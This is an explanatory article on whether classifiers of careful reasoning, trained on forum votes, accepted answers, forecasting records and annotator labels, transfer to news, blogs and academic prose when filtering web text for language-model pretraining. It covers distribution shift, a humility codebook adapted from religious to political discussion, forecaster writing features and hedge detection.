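# Applying classifiers of careful reasoning trained on forum labels to general web text

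## What these classifiers are and why they are moved to web text

An epistemic-virtue classifier is a model that scores a text for careful reasoning. The score is based on habits visible in the text, called epistemic virtues, such as citing evidence, hedging in proportion to doubt, or stating an opposing view fairly. Asking people to judge these habits text by text is slow, so developers often train on weak labels instead. Weak labels are easy-to-collect, indirect signals that stand in for a human judgement of the quality itself. Online communities produce many such signals. Readers vote on comments, askers mark an answer as accepted, forecasting sites record whose predictions came true, and annotators tag comments for researchers.

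A developer can also run the trained classifier on other kinds of text, for instance to select news, blogs and academic prose for a language model's training data. The forum is then the source domain, the kind of text used to train the classifier, and the web pages are the target domain, the kind of text it is applied to. A classifier that works well in the source domain can still work badly in the target domain.

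### One question, two texts

Suppose a town has cut its speed limit to 20 miles an hour, and people want to know whether the roads are safer. On a forum, someone replies, "I think it helped, maybe 70% sure. Injuries went from 41 to 33, but they were already falling before the limit came in. If next year's number goes back up I'll change my mind." The local newspaper attributes the same two figures to the council. It quotes a traffic researcher who points out that injuries had been falling for years, and a drivers' group that considers the limit pointless. The reporter never writes "I think" or gives a probability.

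If the score measures careful reasoning, the two texts should score about the same, since both give the evidence and the main reason to doubt it. But the reply expresses doubt in the first person, while the article quotes an expert, and the replies used to train the classifier contain few quoted experts. The texts also differ in substance. Only the reply says what would change the writer's mind, while the article gives the source of its figures. A single score has to weigh these strengths against each other, and vote counts provide no principled way to do that. It is also unclear how much credit the reporter deserves for quoting the drivers' group, since newsrooms quote two sides by habit.

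A second forum reply might read, "I think, and this is just my opinion, everyone knows these limits are a cash grab." It has two humble phrases and no evidence. A classifier that ranks it above the newspaper article has learned to reward the humble phrasing used on the forum instead of careful reasoning.

Much of the difference between the first reply and the article is register, the way of writing customary in a setting such as a forum reply, a news report or a journal article. Format is the type of web page, such as a news article, comment section or academic writing. The two speed-limit texts have the same topic but different formats. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses one label for topic, such as health or politics, and another for format, such as news article or creative writing.

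An artifact is a feature that predicts the label in the source domain but isn't part of the quality the label is meant to capture. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) compares datasets for detecting arguments. In one of them, the labels are based on five markers, including "so", "if" and "I agree that". People use "so" when they argue, but they can also argue without it. Models scored 0.96 on this dataset, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but no more than 0.63 when transferred to other datasets.

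### The pipeline

The developer first collects forum posts and labels them using a community signal, so a reply with many votes might count as positive. The negatives can be low-voted replies from the same forum or pages drawn at random from the web. A classifier trained against low-voted replies has to learn what separates popular replies from unpopular ones, whereas one trained against random pages can do well just by recognising forum replies. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used random pages as negatives for their DCLM filter, whose positive examples include top-voted answers from a Reddit forum.

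Developers then train the classifier, commonly with fastText, a small program whose features are single words and, optionally, pairs of adjacent words. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes how one matrix maps the words to a short list of numbers and a second matrix maps that list to the two classes. Both operations are linear, so a researcher can compute how much any one word raises or lowers the final score. The model ignores nearly all word order and cannot detect whether a cited figure supports the claim beside it.

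The other common choice is a fine-tuned encoder, a pretrained neural network of modest size that the developer trains further on the labels. An encoder takes context into account, up to a limit. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) examines three web filters, all built on an encoder that has 110 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few hundred words. Unless a long article is split into pieces, only its opening affects the score.

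The developer then runs the classifier over a crawl, a bulk download of public web pages. Li and colleagues assembled a pool of 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A large language model could assess each page against written criteria, but running one over a whole crawl would take too much computation, so developers use small models.

Finally, the developer keeps the top-scoring pages, perhaps the best tenth, or gives them more weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into quality tiers and giving the tiers different weights in training. The report notes that this requires the classifier to rank documents reliably across its full score range. A hard cut-off requires reliable ranking only near the threshold.

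AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose human readers judge 100 web pages and find 20 of them careful. That gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a careful and a careless page, and an AUC of 0.8 means the careful page scores higher in 1,280 of them. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which predicts comment scores in 100 Reddit communities, calls AUC "threshold-free" because it involves no cut-off. This also makes AUC only a rough guide to the performance of a filter that keeps a tenth of the pages, because mistakes near the bottom of the ranking count as much as mistakes near the top.

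Developers already apply classifiers trained on comments to web text for other purposes. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) did this when building *Dolma*, an open corpus of three trillion tokens. They trained two fastText models on a dataset of toxic comments, one to find hateful text and one to find sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. They ran both on sentences from Common Crawl and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold.

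### Why forums, and why the web

Forums are attractive because their labels are plentiful and free. For *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 350 Reddit posts for intellectual humility, the practice of acknowledging one's own intellectual limitations. They conservatively estimated that the work took 40 hours. At that pace, 100,000 posts would take more than 11,000 hours. Even after several rounds of discussion, the annotators agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Votes, by contrast, already exist for millions of posts, and Reddit alone contributed 377 million documents to Dolma.

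The classifiers are applied to web text because most training data comes from the web. In Dolma, Common Crawl supplies 2,479 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens (81%), Reddit 89 billion (about 3%), and academic papers 70 billion (about 2%). A classifier that worked only on forum text would be useful for only a small part of such a corpus.

Developers use the classifier to select careful text in the hope that a language model trained on it will reason more carefully. That assumption could fail even if the classifier transferred perfectly to web text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a related idea, choosing pretraining text about AI to shape a model's behaviour. In its experiments, filtering the existing discussion of AI brought only marginal gains once the training data included positive synthetic documents. Filtering for careful reasoning may have a different effect, but its benefit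 is uncertain.

Most existing web filters are not designed to select for careful reasoning. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), "quality" means a classifier's prediction of how useful a text will be for pretraining, which is a proxy for later benchmark results. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter", arguing that such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". *CuraWeb* (2026) comes closer to measuring epistemic virtue. Reasoning is one of the nine dimensions in its rubric and is scored from 0 to 3, with the top score reserved for rigorous, well-supported text that is free from fallacies. Its labels come from this written rubric rather than from a community's votes.

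### Three kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers distinguish three ways a forum and the web can differ, and more than one can occur at once. Here, x is a text and y is its true label, careful or not.

In covariate shift, the distribution of texts, P(x), differs between domains, but the relation between text and label, P(y|x), stays the same. Length is the simplest example, since forum replies are short. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, collected ratings of argument quality for posts from question-and-answer, debate and review forums, using only posts of 70 to 200 words. A good citation may be as sure a sign of care at word 900 of a magazine feature as at word 90, but a model trained on that corpus was trained on no texts that long.

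Prior shift is a difference in the share of positive texts, P(y). Careful pages may be rarer on the web than careful replies are in a well-run forum. If a classifier flags 80% of careful texts and 10% of careless ones, and half the forum's replies are careful, then 89% of the replies it flags are careful. If only 5% of web pages are careful, the figure falls to 30%, even though the classifier's error rates and AUC are unchanged. *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* (2025), which applies a classifier of knowledge-building moves to comments in several subjects, has a related measurement problem. Where the more advanced moves are rare, a few errors are enough to lower a score averaged over all the classes.

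In concept shift, P(y|x) changes because the same feature relates differently to the label in the new domain. "I think" may signal humility in a forum reply, but journal articles leave the phrase out by convention, so its absence there is not evidence about the author's humility. The definition of the virtue may need revision too. D'Alonzo and colleagues began with a set of labels for humility and arrogance that other researchers had written for conversations about religion. To use the set on political posts, they kept some labels, dropped or adapted others, and added two new signs of arrogance, tribal language and inflated claims to expertise. A change of topic alone required these revisions, and moving from a forum to a journal changes register and format as well.

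Changing the classifier's cut-off can correct for prior shift but not for concept shift, which requires someone to judge again what counts as careful in the new domain.

### How much direct evidence exists

No published study seems to have trained a classifier of careful reasoning on community labels, run it on news, blogs and academic prose, and checked its scores there against human judgements of the reasoning. Several preprints from 2025 and 2026 describe similar studies, and a direct test could exist in a journal or inside a company. Claims about how well these classifiers transfer to web text are so far mostly inferred from related classifiers.

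The most closely related task is argument detection, where a model decides whether a sentence contains an argument. Feger and colleagues trained four models on each of 17 English datasets, drawn from online debates, academic writing, Wikipedia and other genres, and tested each trained model on all the other datasets. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both classes equal weight. The best models averaged 0.79 when tested on the dataset they were trained on. In the transfer tests, 97% of scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.5. The researchers drew equal numbers of argument and non-argument sentences from every dataset, so prior shift cannot explain the drop. Part of it can be explained by differences in how the datasets define an argument.

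Some transfers did succeed. A model trained to spot arguments in online debates about vaccination scored 0.79 on sentences from Wikipedia, so a classifier can sometimes move from forum-like text to edited prose. But judging whether an argument is careful is harder than spotting one, and the model was tested on single sentences rather than whole pages.

Raw scores like these are also hard to compare across domains, because each domain has its own floor and ceiling. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) therefore uses a measure called retention. It compares two classifiers on the same domain, one trained without that domain and one trained on all domains. Retention is the first classifier's gain over an untrained model divided by the second's. If the untrained model scores 0.50, the classifier trained without the domain 0.65 and the one trained on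 all domains 0.80, retention is 0.15/0.30, or 50%.

Other work moves classifiers only between forums or sets of comments. *Where are the Hidden Gems?* (2026) trains models to recognise discussion of software design on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and reports that they perform noticeably worse on developer discussions elsewhere. The comment classifier in *Analysing Knowledge Construction in Online Learning* had a macro F1 of about 0.84 in its home domain. It did about as well in medicine (0.86) and programming (0.82), but noticeably worse in language and music.

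There is less evidence on transfer for classifiers that judge quality than for those that detect presence. Lauscher and colleagues found that one model trained on all three of their forum types did better within the individual types, but every type was in the training data, so this does not test transfer to a new one. *Learning From Revisions* (2021) builds a model of claim quality from users' edits to online claims, and leaves transfer to other platforms, student essays and forum discussions for future work. The humility classifier of D'Alonzo and colleagues is a large language model that works from written definitions. It reached an F1 of 0.74 on the Reddit posts and labelled around 40% of the humble ones neutral, so it makes many errors even before it is applied to other text. Studies of hedge detection, politeness and the prose of accurate forecasters concern single features of careful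 reasoning.

Pretraining quality filters provide evidence of how small classifiers behave on ordinary web pages. For instance, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores on all three filters examined, although the rewriting instructions were to preserve the information and change only its presentation. Many of these filters were trained on a language model's ratings instead of forum votes, so they can't show how well forum votes work as training labels for classifying web text.

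## Checking what the forum label measures and whether it applies to other genres

Before training on a forum label, a developer can check what besides careful reasoning earns a text a high label. Some of these influences, such as the time of posting, have no equivalent on a web page. The developer can then work out what each virtue of careful reasoning would look like in a news report, a blog post or a journal article, where it may appear in different words or not at all.

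### What each label records

A reply's vote count depends on how many people see it. Suppose two replies are equally careful, and 5% of readers vote for each. One goes up within ten minutes and reaches 1,000 readers, while the other goes up a day later and reaches 60. They end up with 50 votes and 3 votes. If the developer counts anything above 10 votes as positive, the two replies get opposite labels. And if early replies tend to be short, the classifier can learn to score short replies as more careful.

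Early votes also affect later ones. Weimer and Gurevych write in *Predicting the Perceived Quality of Web Forum Posts* that when a forum hides posts rated below a threshold, readers no longer see them and so can't vote them back up.

Weimer and Gurevych trained a classifier on star ratings from Nabble, a site that hosted forums on many subjects. They call its target "perceived quality", since the ratings reflect how a community sees a post. Among the classifier's errors, they found ratings that users had given as a quick way to disagree with the opinion in a post instead of writing a reply. They doubted that even a person could predict such ratings without knowing something about the rater. Another post had a low rating for no visible reason, and they suspected that only someone with deep technical knowledge could see the fault. They also cite a study of Amazon reviews in which a review's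 length and the number of stars it gave the product best predicted how helpful readers found it.

Forums differed in what they rated highly. In software forums, a classifier using only forum-specific features, such as the share of quoted text and the number of links and file paths, reached 85% accuracy, against 62% for always guessing the more common class. In a mixed set of other forums, on subjects from Wikipedia to motorbikes, the same kind of features did no better than guessing. Surface features such as length, spelling errors and swear words worked best there, with 71% accuracy against 66% for guessing, but they didn't help in the software forums. A classifier trained on ratings from several forums therefore learns several standards at once.

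An answer is accepted when one person, the asker, decides that it solved their problem. A one-line fix can be accepted without giving any reasons, and a more careful answer may arrive after the asker has stopped looking. The asker may also lack the knowledge to judge the reasoning, since they needed help with the question.

On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and give an award called a delta to replies that change it. Deltas are less likely than votes to reward a reply for matching what the reader already believed, because the person giving the delta starts out disagreeing. But a delta shows that a reply persuaded someone, and a misleading statistic can persuade as well as a sound one. Whether a reply earns a delta also depends on how firmly the person held the opinion.

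Forecast accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but it is noisy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a careful forecaster says 70% and an overconfident one might say 95%. When the event happens, the careful forecaster scores 0.09 and the overconfident one 0.0025, so the overconfident forecaster scores better 70% of the time. Over many such questions the careful forecaster does better, averaging 0.21 against 0.27.

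Forecasting accuracy is informative only over a long record, which describes a person rather than any single comment. If the developer gives every comment by an accurate forecaster a positive label, that person's careless comments get one too. The record also reflects the forecaster's subject knowledge and how close to the event they made each forecast. It doesn't show whether accurate forecasters hedge more in their writing.

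Annotators' labels come closest to a direct judgement of careful reasoning, but they still depend on the written definition, who the annotators are and how much of the conversation they see.

### Labels that depend on the writer

A reader judging a forum answer may rely on what they know about its author. Nakov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *Do Not Trust the Trolls*, crowdsourced credibility labels for answers in community question-answering forums. They trained models to rank the answers by credibility, using features of the user, the answer, the question, the whole thread and the interaction between them.

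User profile features mattered most, especially one the researchers call "trollness". The content of the answer and its similarity to the question were also very relevant. Models using the proposed features closed half the gap between the baseline and a perfect classifier.

*The dark side of news community forums* assumes that a user whom several people have called a troll is likely to be one, and uses this to predict the credibility of comments. This measure of trolling relies on what other members have written about the user over time. *Fact Checking in Community Forums* (Mihaylova, 2018) likewise checks whether an answer is true using the author's profile, the rest of the forum and authoritative outside sources, as well as the answer itself.

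A web page has no forum profile or history of accusations from other members. It may have a byline and a domain name, but a classifier trained on forum posts has learned nothing about how reliable those are. If the developer trains on the text alone, the classifier cannot use the features that were most useful in the study by Nakov and colleagues. It may also pick up substitutes for them, such as phrases that respected members happen to use, which would help it classify forum posts but be of little use elsewhere.

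As a simple check, a developer can try to predict the label from the author's past votes, the time of posting and the length of the reply, without using the text. If these predictions are nearly as accurate as the text classifier's, the developer has little evidence that the classifier has learned anything about reasoning.

### A dispute over tone and complexity

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. In a post there, Brooks and two co-authors describe several analyses of the forum's content from 2024 and 2025. One co-author, Alejandro Botas, used language models to score every fourth post for "epistemic quality". The model received the post, a rubric and relevant context from earlier posts, and returned a score from 1 to 10. Separate rubrics covered reasoning, empirical evidence and other qualities.

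Botas thought the best test might be to have philosophers grade the same posts. As an easier first step, he compared the scores with karma, the forum's vote score, which he called "a flawed stand-in" for epistemic quality. The scores correlated more strongly with karma when he used a more capable model, or a more detailed prompt with the same model. He concluded that the scores reflected real epistemic quality to some extent, but acknowledged that they might also reflect something else that correlates with karma, and that some posts probably reveal information about who wrote them.

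One commenter suggested that the scores might reflect "the tone or complexity of language used", which would also correlate with karma. Another pointed out that a news update with a jobs listing had received a particularly high score for epistemic quality.

In reply, one author agreed that the scores partly measure things that language models confuse with quality, but argued that even crude measures can be useful, which is why the forum has karma. The author also argued that models respond to the specific request in the prompt. Scores for quality correlated more with karma, while scores for controversy correlated more with the number of comments.

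This is evidence that the two prompts measure different things, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because neither prompt has the model rate tone or complexity. A polished, complex style could raise both the quality score and karma without raising the number of comments. The sceptical commenter proposed testing this more directly by having the model score how "well structured" or "articulate" each post is and comparing those scores with karma too. The exchange contains no results from such a test.

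Botas also had a model estimate how famous each author was. These estimates correlated somewhat more with the epistemic quality scores than with the engagement scores, which he considered perhaps reassuring. The correlation could mean that careful writers become well known on the forum, or that the model gives well-known writers higher scores.

These problems are worse for a classifier trained directly on karma because, unlike Botas's models, it has no rubric with instructions to look at reasoning and evidence. Any style that wins votes will therefore raise its scores.

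### Moving a codebook from religion to politics

A label that measures a virtue well on a forum may not suit another genre. D'Alonzo and colleagues adapted a codebook for religious discussion to political discussion, and their revisions show in detail what redefining a virtue for a new genre involves. The original codebook, a set of written definitions by Guo and colleagues, divided humility and arrogance into 13 sub-labels.

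D'Alonzo and colleagues removed three of these, kept ten and added two. They rewrote most of the definitions they kept. After annotating the posts, they were left with seven sub-labels, having dropped five that each appeared in fewer than four posts: empathy, reconsidering beliefs in light of new evidence, personal attacks, prejudice and inflated claims to expertise.

| Sub-label | Sign of | Change from the religious codebook | Posts | Kappa |
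|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges personal beliefs | Humility | Now includes any first-person opinion without contempt | 54 | 0.87 |
| Engages respectfully with diverse perspectives | Humility | Now requires a thoughtful response to the other view | 11 | 0.38 |
| Recognises limits of own knowledge or beliefs | Humility | Reworded for politics, with information sources added | 8 | 1.00 |
| Seeks out new information | Humility | Now includes questions that are not rhetorical | 18 | 0.91 |
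| Polarising or tribal language | Arrogance | New | 21 | 0.67 |
| Condescending attitude | Arrogance | Essentially unchanged | 23 | 0.36 |
| Close-minded absolutism | Arrogance | Strong language now counts only without engagement with other views | 16 | 0.22 |

Some of the changes come from differences between the two subjects. People often hold strong political convictions, and the researchers did not want to treat conviction itself as arrogance, so they added the condition about failing to engage with other views. They removed "embraces mystery" because they considered political discussion to be based more on evidence and concrete outcomes. They also removed "closed to diverse perspectives" because neither annotators nor language models could apply it reliably.

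The third label they removed was "unsupported", which marked claims without adequate evidence. They judged it too subjective for political discussion online, where the pace makes it hard to support every claim. They also compared it to misinformation, which there is no agreed way to identify, and wanted to study humility without fact-checking the debates.

That decision makes sense for Reddit but would suit journal articles poorly, because their readers expect support for most claims and references make that support easier to check. A developer who applied the political codebook unchanged to academic prose would not measure whether the writer cites evidence, which is one of the most important virtues in that genre.

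The political definition of "reconsiders beliefs" refers to new information that challenges earlier assumptions "within the thread". A newspaper article has no thread, so the definition has to change before anyone can apply it to one.

### Agreement on each sign

The seven kappa values in the table average 0.63 but vary widely. The four signs of humility average 0.79, while the three signs of arrogance average 0.42. Annotators agreed well on whether a post contained a first-person opinion or a sincere question, but much less on whether it was respectful, condescending or close-minded, which requires more interpretation. The perfect score for recognising limits is based on only eight posts.

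Including the five rare sub-labels lowers the average to 0.39. Four of the five had a kappa of zero in the final round, but with so few examples, kappa is weak evidence of how clear a definition is. All three annotators later went over every post again and agreed on final labels, so the disagreements don't carry over directly into the data. The disagreements still suggest that another team could reach different labels with the same codebook. Low agreement also limits how accurate a classifier can appear.

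"Acknowledges personal beliefs" is the sign with both high agreement and many examples, accounting for 54 of the 91 humility sub-labels in the final data, but it is also one of the most dependent on register. The researchers added first-person language to its definition to make labelling more objective. This seems to have worked, since agreement rose from 0.37 in the first round to 0.87 in the third. But the clearer definition ties humility more closely to the way people write on forums, so the reply that called the speed limit a cash grab could qualify while the newspaper article could not.

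An experiment in the same study gives another reason to separate the signs of humility from humility itself. The researchers had 355 people discuss political topics with AI chatbots in a simulated forum. For about half of them, a language model checked each comment before it was posted and suggested a humbler version if the comment was not humble. The suggestions raised the average score of participants' comments by about 0.25 on a scale from -1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble), but did not affect how humble participants rated themselves afterwards. The researchers suggest that self-ratings may take longer to change, or that people didn't consider a conversation with bots relevant to their own humility. Participants may also have simply adopted the suggested wording.

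### Recognising humility automatically

D'Alonzo and colleagues first tried to detect humility with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for attributes such as toxicity. Its "bridging" attributes, including curiosity, respect and personal story, are meant to identify comments that help people talk across their differences. The researchers used regression to select the attributes that best predicted their own labels, which were affinity, curiosity, insult, personal story and respect.

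The fit was poor, with an F1 of 0.53 for humble posts and only 0.23 for arrogant ones. Guessing at random in proportion to the labels gave 0.18 and 0.14. The weighted average was higher, at 0.67, because most posts were neutral and the F1 for those was 0.82. Adding the attributes for reasoning and toxicity did not improve it (0.66). A developer could easily have assumed that curiosity and respect were close enough to humility, and would not have discovered the mistake from the weighted average alone.

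The researchers then gave their definitions directly to GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. This raised F1 to 0.66 for humble posts and 0.56 for arrogant ones, with 0.80 for neutral posts and a weighted average of 0.74. When the model labelled a post humble, it was right 76% of the time. It rarely confused humility with arrogance. It labelled many humble posts neutral, partly because it was instructed to choose neutral when in doubt.

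News and academic prose would probably get a neutral label even more often, because they contain few first-person opinions or questions to other people. A neutral label in these genres would be weak evidence about the writer's humility.

It would help to know which signs the model had found in a text, but predicting these individual sub-labels was harder, with a weighted F1 of 0.52 at best. Giving the model the earlier posts in the conversation made its results worse, even though the human annotators had used that context.

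The model also labelled some neutral posts arrogant because they quoted an arrogant comment and added a short response. This error could be more common in news articles, which quote people often. Forum users often mark quotations with a ">" at the start of the line, while reporters usually put them inside their own sentences. An article that fairly reports an angry argument could score worse than one that leaves the argument out.

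### Finding counterparts in other genres

A developer can use the same approach to prepare a classifier for web text, by listing each sign of a virtue on the forum and looking for a sign of the same virtue in the target genre. The table below lists possible counterparts for news, blogs and academic prose. The forum signs for personal opinion, limits of knowledge, seeking information and reconsidering a belief are based on the codebook of D'Alonzo and colleagues. The other entries, including every counterpart outside the forum, are the author's suggestions, and annotators would need to test them on real pages.

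Some signs of careful reasoning on a forum have no good counterpart in other genres. A straight news report, for example, normally leaves out the reporter's opinion, so the reporter has no need to mark it as personal. In these cases the developer should leave the sign out of the score for that genre, because counting it as absent would penalise the writer for following a convention.

Other counterparts are weak evidence of care. Many journals require a section on limitations, so the section's content is better evidence than its presence. Similarly, a newspaper article that quotes a critic shows more care if it gives the critic's actual reasons, but a classifier based on single words can't tell whether it does. Some counterparts may also be missing from the text that the classifier receives, as when a newspaper publishes its correction on a separate page.

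Blogs vary the most. Many are close to forum posts in register, so the signs of careful reasoning used for forums may need little change. Others read like news reports or academic papers, and a developer would do better to judge them by the signs used for those genres.

| Virtue | Forum reply | News report | Blog post | Academic prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing evidence | A link or figure beside the claim | A named source or document | Links in the text, or the writer's own data | References, data and a description of methods |
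| Hedging in proportion to doubt | "I think", "maybe 70% sure" | Doubt attributed to an expert, or "early figures suggest" | Often the same as on a forum | Error ranges, "may", "is consistent with" |
| Stating an opposing view fairly | Restating the other person's point before answering it | Giving a critic's reasons as well as their position | Summarising and linking to the opposing argument | Discussing rival explanations and conflicting results |
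| Marking an opinion as personal | "I think", "in my opinion" | None in a straight report; an "opinion" heading on a column | The same as on a forum | Sometimes "we argue"; often none |
| Recognising limits of one's knowledge | "I'm not sure what to conclude from this" | Saying what the reporter could not confirm | Saying where the writer lacks expertise | Specific limitations of the data or method |
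| Seeking information | A sincere question to another user | Saying that the reporter asked someone for comment | A question to readers | Open questions, though these are a convention |
| Reconsidering a belief | "You've changed my mind" | A correction or follow-up, often on another page | A dated update | A correction or revised version, often separate |
| Saying what would change one's mind | "If next year's number goes up, I'll reconsider" | Usually none | The same as on a forum | A prediction stated before the test |

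## Sorting the learned features: which keep their meaning outside the forum

The counterparts in the table above are guesses about how careful writing might look in each genre. Researchers have measured some of these signs in more than one kind of text, and their results show whether signs that go with good reasoning on a forum also go with it elsewhere.

A sign can fail to transfer because its meaning has changed, which is called concept shift, or because its detector stops working, as when a hedge detector trained on biology papers misses the hedges in a newspaper. A more accurate detector solves only the second problem.

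### Forecasters and stock analysts

The most useful comparison of single features comes from forecasting. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied Good Judgment Open, a public forum where people forecast events as probabilities and can add a written justification. They started with 441 yes-or-no questions and kept 55,099 forecasts with justifications, written by 2,284 people. They ranked these people by Brier score, adjusting each score for how others had done on the same question so that nobody could rank highly by choosing easy questions. Then they compared the writing of the top 500 and the bottom 500.

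Their second dataset consists of 16,044 notes in which professional analysts predict a company's earnings per share. Only 19 analysts met the researchers' minimum of 100 forecasts. Here they compared each note with others by the same analyst, and contrasted the 4,000 most accurate notes with the 4,000 least accurate.

The table shows how the better group differed from the worse group in each dataset. An asterisk marks a difference that stays significant after correction for the number of tests.

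| Feature | Top forecasters on the forum | Accurate notes by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain statements | More* | Fewer* |
| References to the past | More | More* |
| References to the present and future | Fewer* | Fewer* |
| Verbs | Fewer* | Fewer* |
| Nouns | More | More |
| Numbers | More* | More |
| Pronouns overall | Fewer* | No significant difference reported |
| First-person pronouns | More | No significant difference reported |
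| Length | Longer* | No significant difference reported |
| Quoted text | More* | Not measured |
| Difficulty of the language | Harder* | Not measured |

Zong and colleagues left out quotation when they studied the analysts' notes because analysts seldom quote anyone. They left out readability because the notes are all written in a professional style. Both features had separated good forecasters from bad ones on the forum, but neither was usable in professional prose.

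The researchers compared the direction of each feature. They didn't train a classifier on the forum and test it on the notes, so their work doesn't show how much accuracy such a classifier would lose.

They trained classifiers within the forum. A linear model using single words and word pairs could tell the top 500 forecasters from the bottom 500 with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A fine-tuned encoder did about as well (70%). To see what the linear model relied on, they trained a version on three-word phrases and listed those with the largest weights. Some are what one would hope for, such as "it seems unlikely" and "based on the". But "there is no" counted in a forecaster's favour, while "there is a" and "the west" at the end of a sentence counted against.

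Those last phrases have little to do with careful reasoning. One possible explanation is that many of the questions were about dramatic events that then didn't happen, so accurate forecasters often wrote about what was missing. On a web page, "there is no" wouldn't be a sign of accuracy, but the classifier would still give the page a higher score for it.

### Why hedging points both ways

In the first row of the table, the forum result compares different people, while the result for analysts compares notes by the same person. The two results are therefore not enough to conclude that hedging is a strength on forums and a weakness in finance.

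Analysts who hedge more can be more accurate overall even when each analyst's more hedged notes are less accurate. Suppose analyst A hedges in 30% of her sentences and misses her forecasts by 5% on average, while analyst B hedges in 10% of his and misses by 9%. Both hedge more about companies that are hard to predict. A misses by 7% in notes where she hedges in 40% of her sentences, and by 3% where she hedges in 20%. B misses by 11% in notes where he hedges in 15% of his sentences, and by 7% where he hedges in 5%.

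Zong and colleagues suggested this explanation and checked it roughly by correlating each of the 19 analysts' average error with the average share of uncertain statements in their notes. The correlation was −0.24, so analysts who hedged more tended to have smaller errors, as on the forum. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is weak. With 19 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time, and they had not adjusted the errors for how hard each analyst's companies were to predict.

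The analysts expressed more doubt in the notes that turned out to be less accurate. If the explanation is right, they were hedging in proportion to their doubt, as they should. A classifier trained to identify accurate forecasts would learn to score such hedging negatively, whereas one trained to identify accurate forecasters would learn to score it positively. The feature's sign could therefore flip within the same genre, depending on whether the developer labeled forecasts or forecasters.

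A web filter mixes both comparisons, since it ranks pages by different writers on different subjects. A page about whether a new drug works will contain more hedges than a page about the boiling point of water, even if the writers are equally careful. The number of hedges alone can't show whether a writer hedged in proportion to the doubt the subject deserves.

### Hedging in arguments

Hedging is also associated with the label in opposite directions in two common datasets of arguments. Quensel, Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength*, counted hedges in 11,567 comments from Change My View, labeled by whether they earned a delta. They also counted hedges in 5,300 short arguments from debate events, each judged fit or unfit for a speech by 15 to 17 annotators.

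Each additional hedge raised the odds of a delta on Change My View by about 3% but lowered the quality score of the debate arguments by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Personal stories raised the odds of a delta by 15% and lowered the quality score by 0.18. However, when the researchers put several features and their interactions into one model, stories had a positive effect in both datasets, so the reversal for stories depends on what else the model includes.

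These effects are real but tiny. The number of hedges accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the debate scores. The measure of fit for the deltas is about 1%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. The datasets also differ in several ways at once. The debate arguments were limited to 36 words and their writers were told to stay impersonal, so a hedge used up scarce space and a story broke the rules. The comments on Change My View are much longer and address a particular person, who alone decides on the delta.

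A model trained on deltas would slightly favour hedges, while one trained on the debate scores would slightly penalise them. Neither set of labels would provide evidence about news or academic prose.

The hedge count is also imprecise. Quensel and colleagues matched words against a list of hedges and used simple grammatical rules to remove false matches. In one argument against compulsory flu vaccination, they counted "believe" and "should" as hedges in a sentence where the writer flatly opposes the policy. "I believe" only marks whose opinion it is.

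### Finding hedges in news and abstracts

Even if hedging had the same value everywhere, a classifier would still have to recognise it. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) ran an early test of this in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*. They wanted to know whether supporters and opponents of genetically modified crops differ in how scientific they sound. They first had to establish whether scientists hedge more than newspapers do, because earlier writers on scientific language disagreed.

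They collected 648 abstracts from scientific papers and 928 newspaper articles about these crops. Two annotators labelled 200 sentences as certain or uncertain and agreed on 153 usable ones. Of these, 20% of the abstract sentences and 28% of the newspaper sentences were uncertain. Several scholars had claimed the reverse, but the sample is small and the difference was not statistically significant.

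To count hedges in the rest, the researchers trained a detector on phrases that annotators had marked as hedges in biology papers. On biology papers it reached an F score of 88 out of 100. (The F score combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain, with recall, the share of uncertain sentences that the detector flags.) On the new sentences, which were also about biology, the score fell to 65 for abstracts and 57 for news.

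The researchers then chose the settings that worked best on those same 153 sentences to estimate the method's upper limit. The score for abstracts rose to 79, while the score for news fell from 57 to 56.

The reported percentages imply that the detector found 11 of about 15 uncertain sentences from abstracts both before and after tuning. The whole gain came from false alarms, which fell from 8 to 2. In the news sentences, false alarms fell from 13 to 9, but the detector also found two fewer of the 22 uncertain sentences. These counts are too small for the exact gap between abstracts and news to mean much. The failure on news is more informative, because the researchers could see the correct labels when choosing settings and still couldn't make the detector work there.

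One reason is sentence length. The sentences the best detector wrongly flagged averaged 35 words, while the uncertain sentences it missed averaged 22. A long sentence has more chances to contain a phrase from the list, so the detector was partly measuring length.

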